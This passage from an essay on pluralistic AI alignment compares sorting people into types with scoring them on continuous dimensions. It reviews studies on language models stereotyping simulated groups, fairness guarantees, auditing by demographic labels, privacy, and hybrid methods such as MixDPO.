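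They measure success by distortion, which is the highest average satisfaction any fixed mix of responses could give a group's members, divided by the average satisfaction the policy gives them. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as the best fixed mix, and 2 means it achieves half as much. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the policy's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mix.

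This is a stronger guarantee than minimizing the worst group's loss. If one group dislikes every available response, its loss may be the largest whatever the system does, and a worst-group rule then gives the developer no reason to serve anyone else well. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with the best possible for that group, so the system still has to serve the other groups well when one is hard to please. Splitting a group in two also does little harm to the others, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

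How good the guarantee is depends on how alike a group's members are. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose the response they like more, the guaranteed limit on distortion with plenty of data is

(β / 2) × (e<sup>β</sup> + 1) / (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)

For β = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so a group with conflicting preferences might get only 40% of the satisfaction it could have had. If nearly all members share a favourite response that the system is free to give, distortion approaches 1. The method therefore works best when groups resemble types with little variation inside them. It also treats two people with the same labels identically, so it can't help Anna if she disagrees with everyone who shares her labels.

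### How labels turn into stereotypes

Brodkey and colleagues infer each group's preferences from its members' choices. It takes less work to tell a language model which group a person belongs to and have it simulate that person, but the simulated people are often too typical of their group.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, had six models predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and compared the predictions with data from 919 people. They measured exaggeration with the formula

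predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

A γ of zero means no exaggeration, and GPT-4's γ averaged 0.60. If Republicans really averaged 3.8 on loyalty and Democrats 3.2, GPT-4 would predict about 4.2 for Republicans. Four of the other models also exaggerated, one of them very slightly, while Llama 3 8B did the opposite.

People exaggerate party differences too. On a separate set of political questions, survey respondents' guesses about the two parties gave a γ of 0.44, while the models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Explaining the bias to a model and asking it to revise its answer reduced Jeoung and colleagues' measure of stereotyping on the moral questions for five of the six models, but did not eliminate the stereotyping.

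Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for their likely answers. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a single characteristic explained. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but explained 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models.

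A model can produce figures like these by exaggerating the gaps between groups, making members of each group too similar, or both. If politics explains 10% of the variation among people, halving the spread within each group raises the share to 31%, even if the gaps between groups stay the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the gaps between groups grew as well. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the US questions, the typical gap was 2.3 times its real size. On one international question, about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points in reality but by 74 in the model's answers.

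Part of the effect may come from asking the models for a single best guess. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals say yes to a question, the best guess is yes for every conservative and no for every liberal, so even a perfect forecaster's guesses would make politics look decisive. But the models also overstated the importance of demographics when they gave a probability for each answer, so asking for a single guess doesn't explain the whole effect. The larger model in each family usually exaggerated more than the smaller one. None of the four models is among today's strongest, but this pattern gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

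The overall results showed little sign of this failure. When the models gave probabilities, the combined distribution of their answers to the US questions almost exactly matched people's. Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical model is an extreme case of the same failure because it matches the whole population while reversing both of its groups.

Adding personal details to a prompt can replace stereotyped, exaggerated differences between countries with differences that are too small. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) used four models to simulate survey respondents from up to six countries. When the prompt gave only a country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. When it also gave a detailed persona, they were 14% to 59%. The detailed personas still usually scored best on standard accuracy measures, which compare each country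 with its own survey results and don't measure whether the countries differ by the right amount.

The personas may explain much of the shrinkage. The researchers drew the personas' traits from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have any given belief. A developer who describes people by dimensions can make the same mistake by drawing each person's scores from a generic population. Chae and colleagues' measure also ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without affecting it.

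Labels can also lead a model to describe a group as outsiders see it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the imitations. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

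Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it, while members rarely state their identity when they write about other things. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name reduced the problem but did not remove it. They tested models from 2023, but newer models also learn from text whose authors' identities are mostly unknown.

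### The case for types

Labels need care because they can encourage stereotyping, but one practical advantage of types over numbers is that people can recognize a named group and argue about how a system treats it. If a chatbot misrepresents Catholics, Catholics can say so, and a journalist can check. It is hard for anyone to object to how a system treats people who score 3.8 on loyalty.

This argument works much better for social groups than for the types that researchers find in survey data. Catholics have churches, newspapers and spokespeople, while the "neutrals" of the moral foundations studies have none of these, and most would not think of themselves as a group. A statistical type gains the political advantages of a group only if its members accept the label.

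Groups also make it easier for institutions to represent people. A committee that oversees an AI system has a limited number of seats, and reserving one for rural residents is easier than reserving one for a region of a five-dimensional space. But an organizer can also represent people without sorting them into types, by choosing members at random or by checking that their scores on the main dimensions are spread as widely as the population's.

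Auditing is another strong argument for labels. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) examined how strongly a trained model favoured the responses that people had preferred. In two datasets, the model tended to fit people from the less common education groups worse than average. An overall average that counts every comparison equally largely hides this, because small groups contribute few comparisons. Without labels, the researchers could not have seen which groups the model fit worse. Labels can serve this purpose without standing for types. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible as a way to define and audit a population, and warn against assuming that each group has one standard viewpoint.

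A label also reveals less about a person than a detailed profile does. Anna's five foundation averages can each take 31 values, which allows 28.6 million combinations. Many will never occur, but a full set of scores could single her out in a large database, whereas one of eight labels could not. This privacy advantage disappears if the developer keeps the answers used to assign the label. A label can even be more dangerous than a score if it names a persecuted religion or a banned political movement.

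Detailed profiles also carry a risk of manipulation. Someone who knows that Anna cares far more about fairness than purity knows which argument is likely to persuade her. An and Du list among the open problems how to protect minority values without excessive personalization or targeted manipulation of the models built for particular subgroups. Since their concern covers subgroups as well as individuals, sorting people into types may reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

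Offering several answers is safer in this respect, because the user can choose without giving the system a profile. However, Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could use a small model to choose for the user, based on the user's characteristics and past behaviour. The user would have less to read, but the system would again need a profile.

### The case for dimensions

The main argument for dimensions is accuracy. When people differ in several ways, sorting them into a few groups loses much of that variation, which can change the advice a person gets. In the earlier example of the brother who stole from his employer, a system that put Anna in the closest group would tell her to report him, although she would rather persuade him to confess.

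This accuracy depends on enough data about each person. A system that has seen only two of Anna's choices can't estimate five scores reliably, and the average of a well-chosen group may be a better guess. The advantage of dimensions should therefore grow the more a person uses the system, if their answers are consistent.

Dimensions also let a system describe someone who is conservative about family life and liberal about immigration without classing them as a traditionalist or a progressive. But everyone still has to fit on the scales that the designer chose. A single fairness score, for example, hides the difference between equality and proportionality. If someone's main concern isn't on any of the scales, the system may miss it, just as a typology would.

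Mixed and changing views are easier to represent with dimensions than with types. If a system splits loyalty scores at 3.4, as in the earlier example, and a user's score rises from 3.3 to 3.5, the system switches from the lower group's average to the higher group's for that user. With a continuous scale, the system can adjust its behaviour gradually as the user's score changes.

A system that adjusts after every choice could also treat a bad mood as a change of values. Some real changes are sudden. Someone who joins or leaves a strict religious community may change many answers at once, and a system designed for gradual change would take a long time to catch up.

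### Combining groups with continuous variation

A hybrid can use a group as a starting point and then learn how each member differs from it. The simplest version is

estimate = group average + r × (person's score − group average)

where r is the share of the variation within the group that reflects lasting differences rather than noise. For Anna's 3.8 on loyalty and a group average of 3.0, the estimate is 3.0 if r is 0, as for a pure type, 3.4 if r is 0.5, and 3.8 if r is 1. A developer can measure r by asking the same people again, so nobody has to decide in advance whether the group is a type.

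This approach also limits stereotyping if the group averages come from real people's answers instead of a language model's associations. If politics explains only 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, the averages for different political groups will be close together, and a person's politics will barely affect the estimate. Small groups are harder to estimate because their averages are noisy. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards that of the wider population. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can make an unusual minority look more like the majority than it is.

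Another kind of hybrid leaves social labels out of training and uses them only to check the results. MixDPO works this way. Standard direct preference optimization assumes that one number, β, describes how strongly everyone's choices depend on the difference in reward between two responses. MixDPO lets β vary continuously and averages over its possible values:

P(a preferred to b) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)

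The software estimates the distribution of β from the choices, without data on who belongs to which group. Imai and colleagues found that, on the PRISM dataset, this improved the average fit across social groups and did about as well as the standard method when every comparison counted equally.

In MixDPO, β is always positive, so the model can represent one person who strongly prefers a response and another who slightly prefers it, but not two people who disagree about which response is better. A fuller hybrid would give each person their own weights on shared features, as Barreto and colleagues do, and then check the results for each social group.

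Checking results this way is also better for privacy than storing a label for every user, because the developer needs labels only from a sample of people who agree to provide them. With 400 members of a group, the margin of error for a percentage is about 5 points. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would need about 20,000 people to include 400 members, so recruiting members directly would usually be cheaper.

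Even an audit depends on how people are divided into groups. An average that counts every group equally will change if the developer splits one education category in two, just as the moderation setting did. A developer who reports such an average should also publish each group's result and size, and repeat the audit with several different groupings.
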